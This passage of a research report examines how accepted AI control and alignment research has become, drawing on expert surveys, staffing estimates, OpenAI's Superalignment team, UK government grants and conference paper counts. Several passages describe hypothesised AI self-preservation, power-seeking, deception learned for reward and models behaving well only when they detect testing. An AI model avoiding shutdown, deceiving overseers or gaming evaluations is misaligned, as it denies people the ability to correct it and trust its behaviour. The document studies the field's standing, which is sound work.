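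The 2023 survey also shows which part of the argument researchers found least convincing. It asked how likely it was that some of the most advanced systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, that a system would "take actions to attain power". Loss of control becomes much more plausible if systems do this without anyone telling them to.

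Machines might do so because, as Russell and colleagues argued, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources help with almost any task. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 per cent had heard of it. About 77 per cent nevertheless agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

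Field's percentages are rough because the survey had 111 respondents, and some of them may have understood the idea without knowing its name. Learning the argument may also make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. The same ambiguity affects AI Impacts' 2023 figures, in which people who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median probability of 9 per cent and those who had thought little gave 5. Still, Field's results suggest that many experts accept catastrophic risk as a proper concern for their discipline without having met one of the main arguments for it. Eminent researchers may have influenced them, but their view could equally come from a general feeling that powerful technology needs care.

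### A different question, and a much smaller number

In the summer of 2024 a group at University College London (UCL) asked researchers about AI without mentioning extinction or asking for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the answers and sorted them into categories, placing some in as many as three.

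| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it. They present the 3 per cent figure as a correction to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

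The size of each category depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives at most 12 per cent, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. That would be a larger group than malicious use, but one could just as fairly combine malicious use with misuse, for a total of about 20 per cent. On any reasonable grouping, loss of control was the main worry of a small minority.

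This result is consistent with AI Impacts' 38 per cent, though the two look very different. A researcher may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she already sees it every day. The UCL survey found that 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good results more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad result at least a 5 per cent chance.

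The two surveys agree on how control ranks among other concerns. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When they ranked the developments by how many respondents chose "extreme", a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals came seventh. Tenth was AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing people's role in decisions. Nevertheless, for each of the eleven developments, at least 30 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

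O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey only once, a year after the extinction statement, so it cannot show whether the warnings changed anyone's priorities. Extinction received public attention in 2023, but the survey found that it was not most researchers' leading concern by the following summer.

### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, similarly complained that many of AI Impacts' questions took the viewpoint of people who fear an existential catastrophe.

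There is good evidence that the form of such questions affects the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers and may be less suggestible, but a median of 5 per cent is still not a measurement of the danger. In the 2019 survey, which also went to NeurIPS and ICML authors, the median for an extremely bad result was only 2 per cent.

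Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. In her FAQ she defends them mainly as evidence of what researchers think, since people had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried. For that purpose, the fact that so many respondents gave a probability above zero matters more than whether the true figure is 2 per cent or 10. She also replies that half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday harms before any mention of extinction. But she admits that some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. Of twelve people who explained why they had declined the 2024 survey, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, and one of these two thought that long-term risks already drew attention away from present problems.

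Her own complaints about the UCL survey concern who answered it. She puts its response rate at 4 per cent and says the UCL researchers reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. She also criticises them for using an unclear method to choose whom to invite and for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys.

Some of these complaints have held up better than others. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were about 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 they invited, so Grace's figure is more informative. They offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. But they explain in their 2026 paper that they chose people at random from those who had written preprints in four areas of computer science, and that they kept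 only completed surveys whose respondents had consented.

The UCL survey's sample was also broader than AI Impacts'. It included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, while Grace and colleagues invited only researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Those researchers are closer to the community whose acceptance control research needs, because they review one another's papers. AI Impacts is also the better source on how opinions changed, since it repeated its questions. The UCL survey is the better source on what researchers think about unprompted. Neither survey included questions about how respondents would treat a control paper or a job applicant, and researchers may review papers differently than their survey answers suggest.

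### Opinion after 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment on the general question doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task moved closer again, from 2047 to 2042.

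The doubling reflects a small shift in answers. Across all versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent rose from about 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024. The response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent over the same period, which makes the comparison less secure. The team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds the names of people to survey.

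Even if the rise is real, it came a year and a half after the extinction statement, and by then researchers had seen several new generations of models. The 2023 warnings may have slowly raised concern, or the new models may have.

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research filled some of the gap by publishing twelve interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he considered absurdly high. The interviews cannot show which views are typical. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that members of safety teams were overrepresented and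 that people with something to say were more likely to accept.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In October 2023, half a year after the pause letter, 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. The earlier question was about AI progress in general, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that support for restraint has become much wider since then.

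## Jobs and money for control research

Hiring is a harder test of AI safety research's standing than researchers' support for it in surveys, because someone has to pay for the work. The most detailed public staff counts come from Stephen McAleese, who measured them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full-time work. In 2022 he estimated about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500, for a total of 1,100, up from 400.

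### Counting the staff

McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated the number of staff at each from its website, LinkedIn and publications. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out subjects such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. That definition is closer to control research than most. His 2025 list is looser and includes several companies that sell AI security.

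Technical staff doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26 per cent a year. If the 2023 warnings had sped up hiring, growth should have been slower before them, but estimates of earlier growth are about the same. McAleese's 2022 model gave 28 per cent a year since 2000. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed in 2022 that the field had grown from about 30 people in 2017 to 100, which is 27 per cent a year.

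McAleese's old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 620, which suggests faster growth after 2022. But he had also become better at finding people. Five university groups on the new list, at Stanford, Berkeley, Wisconsin, Northeastern and Peking University, already existed in 2022 but were not named on the old list. They account for 57 of the 136 additional FTEs.

None of these figures is precise enough to rule out a change. McAleese's range for 2022 was 99 to 558 technical FTEs. The field grew by 10 per cent a year if the true numbers were 450 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, but by 59 per cent a year if they were 200 and 800. His 2025 curve for earlier years is even less reliable, because he assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. The curve therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader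 who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in total, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

Readers also corrected the recent figures. A member of Russell's centre at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. One organisation appeared twice, and another version of the count gives 604 instead of 620. Several people pointed out that McAleese had missed Chinese institutes and academics who study safety without using the label. He also left out laboratory staff who work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that his revisions always went upwards and suggested he might still be undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent.

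McAleese acknowledged that he was counting people at AI safety organisations. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an update written between the two counts, he suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organisations. His method is therefore weakest for universities, where acceptance by other researchers matters most.

The non-technical total is even harder to interpret. It rose from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, or 71 per cent a year. Some of that growth is certainly real, since about 195 of the 2025 staff worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. But the 2025 list also includes older organisations that McAleese had not counted in 2022, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. A researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 listed staff thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

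Growth of 26 per cent a year was also slow by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, an average of 78 per cent a year.

### The laboratories

| Employer | Technical safety FTEs, 2022 | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| Meta | Not listed | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Did not exist | 50 |
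| Russell's centre at Berkeley | 25 | 10 (about 18, according to a member) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10 | Ended technical research in 2024 |

These are McAleese's estimates, and he had little confidence in the 2022 figure for Anthropic. Even so, the estimates for OpenAI are surprising, because OpenAI made the most prominent promise of 2023.

On 5 July, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a control research team called "Superalignment", led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team set itself four years to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. The team would check that system by using other AI systems to help people judge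 its work, searching its internal workings for problems, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's tests caught them.

Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but did not mention the pause letter or the extinction statement. Sutskever and Altman had both signed the extinction statement, so the same concern may have motivated the signatures and the new team. But some of the team's jobs were not new. The company already had people working on alignment, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports Leike's remark that most of them had joined the team.

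The recruitment appeal is better evidence of the subject's standing. Sutskever and Leike called alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful researchers who had never worked on it that "this is your time to make the switch!" Seven years earlier, the *Concrete Problems* group had avoided talk of extreme scenarios so as not to put such researchers off, but OpenAI was now using the extreme scenario to recruit them.

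The company also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and reserved 20, those 20 would be only 5 per cent of the total once it had 400. According to one source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

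Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never came close to receiving 20 per cent and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. The sixth said the problem had been there from the start. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. Leike publicly confirmed part of their account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

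Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team of about 25 and moved those who remained to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that safety work should concentrate on testing models under development. OpenAI continued to do safety research, but it no longer had the group with a mandate to work on systems that did not exist yet. The episode shows that a company could consider control research respectable enough to advertise and still give its products priority when chips were scarce.

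### Governments

Britain hired more visibly than any other government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced its taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). The announcement came after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain the decision to create the taskforce.

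When Ian Hogarth arrived as chairman of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who specialised in the most advanced AI systems. By September he had recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth measured progress in combined years of experience, which had risen from 3 to more than 50. In his second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the figure was 150. One veteran could add ten years to such a total, so the later headcounts are more useful. The taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, had over 30 technical researchers in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

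Hogarth's first report cites neither of the 2023 documents, but it names several people connected with them. Bengio joined the advisory board. Krueger, who had suggested the extinction statement, helped plan the research, and Hendrycks's centre became a partner. The warnings may have helped Hogarth find these people, or he may simply have approached the few specialists there were.

The institute's research areas include alignment and control, but also cyberattacks, the effect of AI on people's opinions, and how society can adapt, so only some of the 100 do control research. A government had become another possible employer for former laboratory staff such as Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist.

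Other governments hired fewer technical researchers, as far as McAleese could tell. In his 2025 list, he counted 50 people at the European AI Office and 10 at the American institute, all as non-technical. That is too strict for the American institute, which made Paul Christiano, a technical researcher, its head of AI safety in 2024.

### Universities

No published data appear to track faculty posts, job advertisements or doctoral applications in control research over time, so nobody can say whether universities became more willing to hire in the subject after 2023.

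The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Yarin Gal kept his associate professorship at Oxford when he became research director of the British taskforce. Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 for an assistant professorship in Montreal in "Robust, Reasoning, and Responsible AI", a title that does not include control or alignment. The University of York opened a publicly funded doctoral centre in safe AI the same year, though its emphasis on proving autonomous systems safe is closer to reliability engineering than to control research.

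Also in 2024, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed. Nearly all the university groups on McAleese's 2025 list date from 2022 or earlier. The only later one led by a professor is Shi Feng's, at George Washington University. This doesn't prove that universities stopped hiring, because new groups are hard to find and older ones may have grown. Krueger's own group, for example, grew from 7 people to 15 between the two counts.

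### Applicants to training programmes

The closest proxy for student demand is applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7 per cent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, lists 461 applicants for summer 2023. If that is right, applications grew by about 68 per cent a year between 2023 and 2026.

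Ryan Kidd of MATS gave a slightly higher figure in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), writing that applications were growing 1.8-fold each year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. The second figure is close to McAleese's 26 per cent but isn't independent confirmation, because Kidd supplied some of the data for McAleese's 2025 count.

More people wanted to do this work than employers could hire. An April 2026 review of the job market projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year, at least three times the number of technical staff McAleese had counted in 2025. Although a famous signatory can attract students quickly, supervisors need years of experience, and the review found that organisations were short of senior researchers who could fill that role.

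The applications show that many technically trained people no longer saw the subject as a danger to their careers, but not why. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, so there is almost no earlier trend to compare with. One critic of the programme has argued that the prospect of well-paid machine-learning jobs in industry attracts most of its applicants. Above all, a three-month fellowship is a much smaller commitment than a doctorate, and university departments have no say in who gets a fellowship.

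### Non-profits

Bengio's LawZero has the clearest connection to the warnings, because he founded it to work on the problem he had described. McAleese listed 10 full-time-equivalent staff there in 2025. Those jobs are a real addition, but one convinced scientist used his own reputation to create them, so they are little evidence about his colleagues.

The larger new non-profits have weaker links to the warnings. METR, with 31 people in 2025, and Apollo Research, with 19, test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and McAleese lists both under 2023. But METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before it became independent. The companies wanted their products tested, so METR would have had work without any open letter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field,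 instead moved from technical research to advocacy in 2024.

### Research grants

Grants are a better test of academic standing than laboratory jobs, at least when university researchers can apply and other scientists judge the proposals.

| Date | Funder | Sum | Could academics apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with the donor Open Philanthropy | $20 million | Yes |
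| December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Yes, including doctoral students |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $40 million | Yes |
| July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million, later £27 million | Yes, from any country |

About a month before the pause letter, the National Science Foundation announced its programme on the safety of systems that learn, which covered ordinary reliability as well as control. A donor who already feared the risk paid part of the cost, but America's main public funder of computer science had still opened a competition in AI safety before either document appeared.

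OpenAI's programme offered grants of between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and a one-year fellowship worth $150,000 to graduate students. It grew out of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded five months later.

The British fund, the Alignment Project, is the best evidence that academics outside the existing community would work on the subject if someone paid them. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes a £15 million fund for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) lists awards of £50,000 to £1 million and research priorities that include cryptography, computational complexity theory and cognitive science, so a complexity theorist could apply without becoming a machine-learning researcher.

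The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to Griffin (2026), *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, a news item from a company that sells grant-writing software. In February 2026 the organisers announced the first 60 grants in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft had also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If Griffin's figure is right, roughly one application in thirteen succeeded, with an average grant of £450,000.

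Some of this money created academic jobs directly. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that two years of British funding pay for five full-time researchers at a research institute in Tübingen to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. This matters for control because tests can't catch a model that behaves well only when it detects them. In Canada, Amii (2026) names Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang among four researchers with grants through a government-backed safety programme.

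The money may not last. Griffin expected a second round in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme that year unlikely and promises only that other academic grants will follow. A two-year grant gives a department little reason to hire a professor, because that commitment lasts for decades.

Government "AI safety" money also funds work on other subjects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports that the same institute gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in total, to study what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other essential services rely on AI. This work is useful, but very little of it is control research.

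### A third of research budgets

In an October 2023 paper, Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty co-authors, including Russell and Krueger, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

A share of the budget has an advantage over a fixed sum because safety spending must grow with spending on more capable systems. But "safety and ethical use" covers filters for offensive output and audits for discrimination as well as alignment, so a company could spend a third of its budget this way and do hardly any control research.

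No large company or government appears to have adopted the target by October 2026. If one claimed to have met it, outsiders could not easily check, because AI companies do not usually publish their safety spending. Among large laboratories, OpenAI has publicly come closest. Three months before the proposal, it promised 20 per cent, but only of the computing power it had already secured.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of the gap. McAleese counted 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, about 0.5 per cent of its 3,000 employees. Many employees do no research, and he probably missed people who work on safety part of the time. But even if he missed nine out of every ten safety researchers, the share would be only 5 per cent.

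## Publication and peer review of control research

Publication shows more directly than hiring what the field accepts, because most conference reviewers have no stake in a paper's subject. AI safety papers have multiplied at the leading conferences since 2023, but few are mainly about losing control of advanced AI, and the totals are weaker evidence of what reviewers accept than they seem.

### The rise in safety papers

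In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing, and three cover the ethics of AI. The safety share is the percentage of accepted papers classified as safety.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
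|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size over these years, so the share of papers on safety is a better guide than the raw number. That share grew about thirteenfold. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. About 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences, where the researchers whose acceptance matters most to control research publish.

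Silva counted these papers to argue that AI safety has come to dominate the field while neglecting racism. None of the 2,182 safety papers names a Black community in its abstract. A steep rise in safety research suits that argument, but Silva defined safety fairly narrowly, which keeps the totals down.

Under that definition, safety research tries to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems to guard against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ordinary reliability work, such as making an image classifier work on blurred photographs, is classified separately. The definition is closer to control research than most definitions of AI safety, though it also covers research on people misusing an obedient system.

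Silva had a language model sort the 69,290 papers in two stages. The model first used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability, or other. If the class was unclear, the model chose ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover a lost one. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second stage, the model followed longer instructions to rate how central safety was to each paper, and it dropped 990 papers in which safety was a minor topic.

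A second model, from a different developer, then repeated both stages on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98 per cent of cases at the first stage and 85 per cent at the second. Most papers passed the second stage, so much of the agreement there could have been due to chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the second-stage result was 0.46.

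One researcher judged 34 papers on which the models disagreed at this stage and agreed with the main model on 29 of them. The researcher was on the team that wrote the definitions, so the check was not fully independent. Mistakes at the second stage could plausibly change the total by a few hundred papers, but they could not produce a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

One of the sorting rules may exaggerate the rise. Under it, attacks on image classifiers count as reliability research but attacks on large language models count as safety research. Many researchers switched from images to language models during these years, so someone who had always studied such attacks could move into the safety class without becoming more worried about advanced AI.

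### What the new papers are about

Silva also gave each safety paper one main subject. Three subjects make up 72 per cent of the total.

| Main subject | What it involves | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what goes on inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as its developers intend | 398 |
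| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot fully check | 113 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 37 |
| Monitoring | Watching a model for signs of trouble | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead the people who oversee them | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could do great harm | 11 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 3 |
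| Control | Limiting the harm an untrusted model could do | 2 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 1 |

The remaining 402 papers deal mostly with defences against attack, filters, and tests for harmful output. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent of the safety class. Silva remarks that the field's public case rests on catastrophic risks that are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

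How much of this counts as control research depends on whether the large categories are included. Scalable oversight, agent foundations, monitoring, scheming, model organisms and control add up to 187 papers, about one in 370 accepted papers. Including all the alignment training papers raises the share to about one in 120. Adding interpretability raises it to about one in 50, but many interpretability researchers simply want to understand how neural networks work. Thirty-seven per cent of the safety abstracts do not mention any kind of harm, and reviewers can accept such papers without forming an opinion about loss of control.

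The subjects of safety papers have also changed. In 2020 more than half were attempts to understand models. By 2025 about 60 per cent were attempts to attack models, defend them or constrain their behaviour. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subject, fell from 18 per cent of safety papers to less than 1 per cent because the rest of the field grew much faster. It accounted for 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025.

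The totals for the smallest categories are probably too low, because each paper is counted only under its main subject. A paper that uses interpretability to detect when a model is lying could reasonably go under either interpretability or deception. The model used to classify the papers was also given only their abstracts. An author who expects sceptical reviewers may write an abstract about "reliable supervision" and leave the discussion of scheming to the last page, much as *Concrete Problems* did in 2016.

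Silva also left out company reports, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), workshops, and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are a natural place for tests of dangerous capabilities. The count of 28 papers therefore understates how much work of this kind exists. It better reflects how much had reached the main programmes under its own name, which matters more for legitimacy, although the single label causes it to miss some of that work too.

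### Other ways to draw the boundary

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the titles and abstracts of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshops, for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both.

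If the mixed papers count as safety research, the safety share is 3.4 per cent, close to the 3.1 per cent that Silva found over the whole period. But the two totals contain largely different papers. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's first-stage classification put only 27 per cent in safety, 31 per cent in reliability and 32 per cent in general machine learning. Some papers in the last group used safety vocabulary in another sense, as researchers do when they call a cautious learning method "conservative". The two classifications agreed much better on ethics, where 81 per cent of the papers matched.

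Roytburg and Miller's study is of limited use for judging the trend, because the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available to them. They mainly examined who works with whom, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations linked authors from the same side of the divide between safety and ethics. Their network contained only safety and ethics papers, so it does not show whether safety researchers also work with other machine-learning researchers.

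Safety research in the widest sense was growing well before 2023. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for work on safe, robust or aligned AI, added papers from the references of influential ones, and kept 383 after reading the results. The number of papers per year had been increasing since 2016. The search ended on 1 November 2023, so it includes very little that could have been written in response to the public warnings.

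Most of these papers would not count as control research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", a group that includes research on corrigible systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use their results to argue against treating safety as mainly a matter of existential risk. By their definition, AI safety had been respectable for years, but control research was a minor part of it.

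### Submissions and acceptance rates

Readers cannot judge how reviewers feel about a subject from the number of accepted papers unless they also know how many were submitted. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 2,500 each year. In the first year, 500 submissions are about safety and reviewers accept 125 of them, the same one in four as for other subjects, so safety papers make up 5 per cent of those accepted. The next year, 1,000 submissions are about safety, but reviewers have grown tired of the subject and accept only 160. The safety share of accepted papers rises to 6.4 per cent, even though the acceptance rate for safety papers has fallen from 25 to 16 per cent.

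Silva collected no submission numbers, so the real rise could have come from more submissions, more lenient reviewers, or both. The figures make a blanket refusal by reviewers unlikely. If reviewers in 2025 had accepted safety papers at a fifth of the usual rate, they would have had to make up about a third of all submissions to reach 6.4 per cent of the accepted papers. A milder prejudice is harder to rule out, because at half the usual rate, about 13 per cent of submissions would have been enough.

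ICLR is the most promising place to look for an answer because it publishes its reviews and scores, including those of most papers it rejects. Authors also choose a subject category when they submit, but the relevant category for the 2025 conference was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Its acceptance rate would therefore cover work on discrimination and private data as well as control research. For a useful comparison, someone would have to classify the rejected papers one by one, as Silva did with the accepted ones, for several years before and after 2023.

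A study that uses acceptance rates to measure the standing of control research would have to account for the quality of submissions. When a subject becomes popular, newcomers submit weaker papers, and the acceptance rate can fall even as reviewers' respect for the subject rises. Reviewers' written comments would help show whether they rejected papers for flaws such as a missing experiment or because they thought nobody should be studying the question.

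### "Too speculative"

One paper submitted to two conferences shows how hard that distinction can be to draw. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) used the terms of modern machine learning to make the case for worrying about loss of control. It argued that future systems trained like today's best models could learn to act deceptively because deception earned them higher rewards. It did not report an experiment on such systems, since none existed.

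ICML rejected *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* in the spring of 2023, around a month after the pause letter. According to theviolethour's sympathetic blog essay *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, the reviewers had liked the paper, but the chair overruled them because it was "too speculative". Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, said on Twitter that ICML allowed position papers, which argue for a view without presenting new results, but that he had been told the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

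Richard Ngo's complaint survives in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a discussion on a forum that exists to mock the community he belongs to. The person who started the discussion thought ICML had done its job, because the paper was neither theory nor experiment. Another participant was alarmed that the reviewers might have understood the paper and still approved of it.

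Both accounts of the rejection are second-hand, and the only words available from the decision are the few that Ngo chose to quote. If the accounts are accurate, one senior person, not the reviewers, blocked the paper. Under the conference's rules, as quoted in the forum post, a paper could be judged on what it had objectively established "and/or" its potential impact, so a position paper could qualify on potential impact alone. But the chair had to judge that potential, and someone who thinks machines of this kind are a fantasy will judge it to be low. The word "speculative" may reflect a weakness in the method, a dislike of the topic, or both.

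Earlier decisions suggest that a paper's form mattered a good deal. In 2021, two years before the warnings, NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues presented a formal version of instrumental convergence as a theorem. They proved that, in a certain class of simplified environments, the best plan for most possible goals keeps many options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

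Ngo and colleagues were more successful at ICLR, which accepted their paper for its 2024 conference. The published abstract still describes it as a position paper and discusses "hypothetical" future systems, so they did not win acceptance by removing the speculation. The two decisions do not necessarily mean that researchers' views had changed in between.

Ngo and colleagues had also revised the paper, posting a new version in September 2023, shortly before the ICLR deadline, and it may have been better. Different reviewers at a different conference made the decision. Chance plays a large part in such decisions. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review nearly 900 of the same submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. One would therefore often expect a paper to be rejected once and then accepted, even if nobody's attitude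 had changed.

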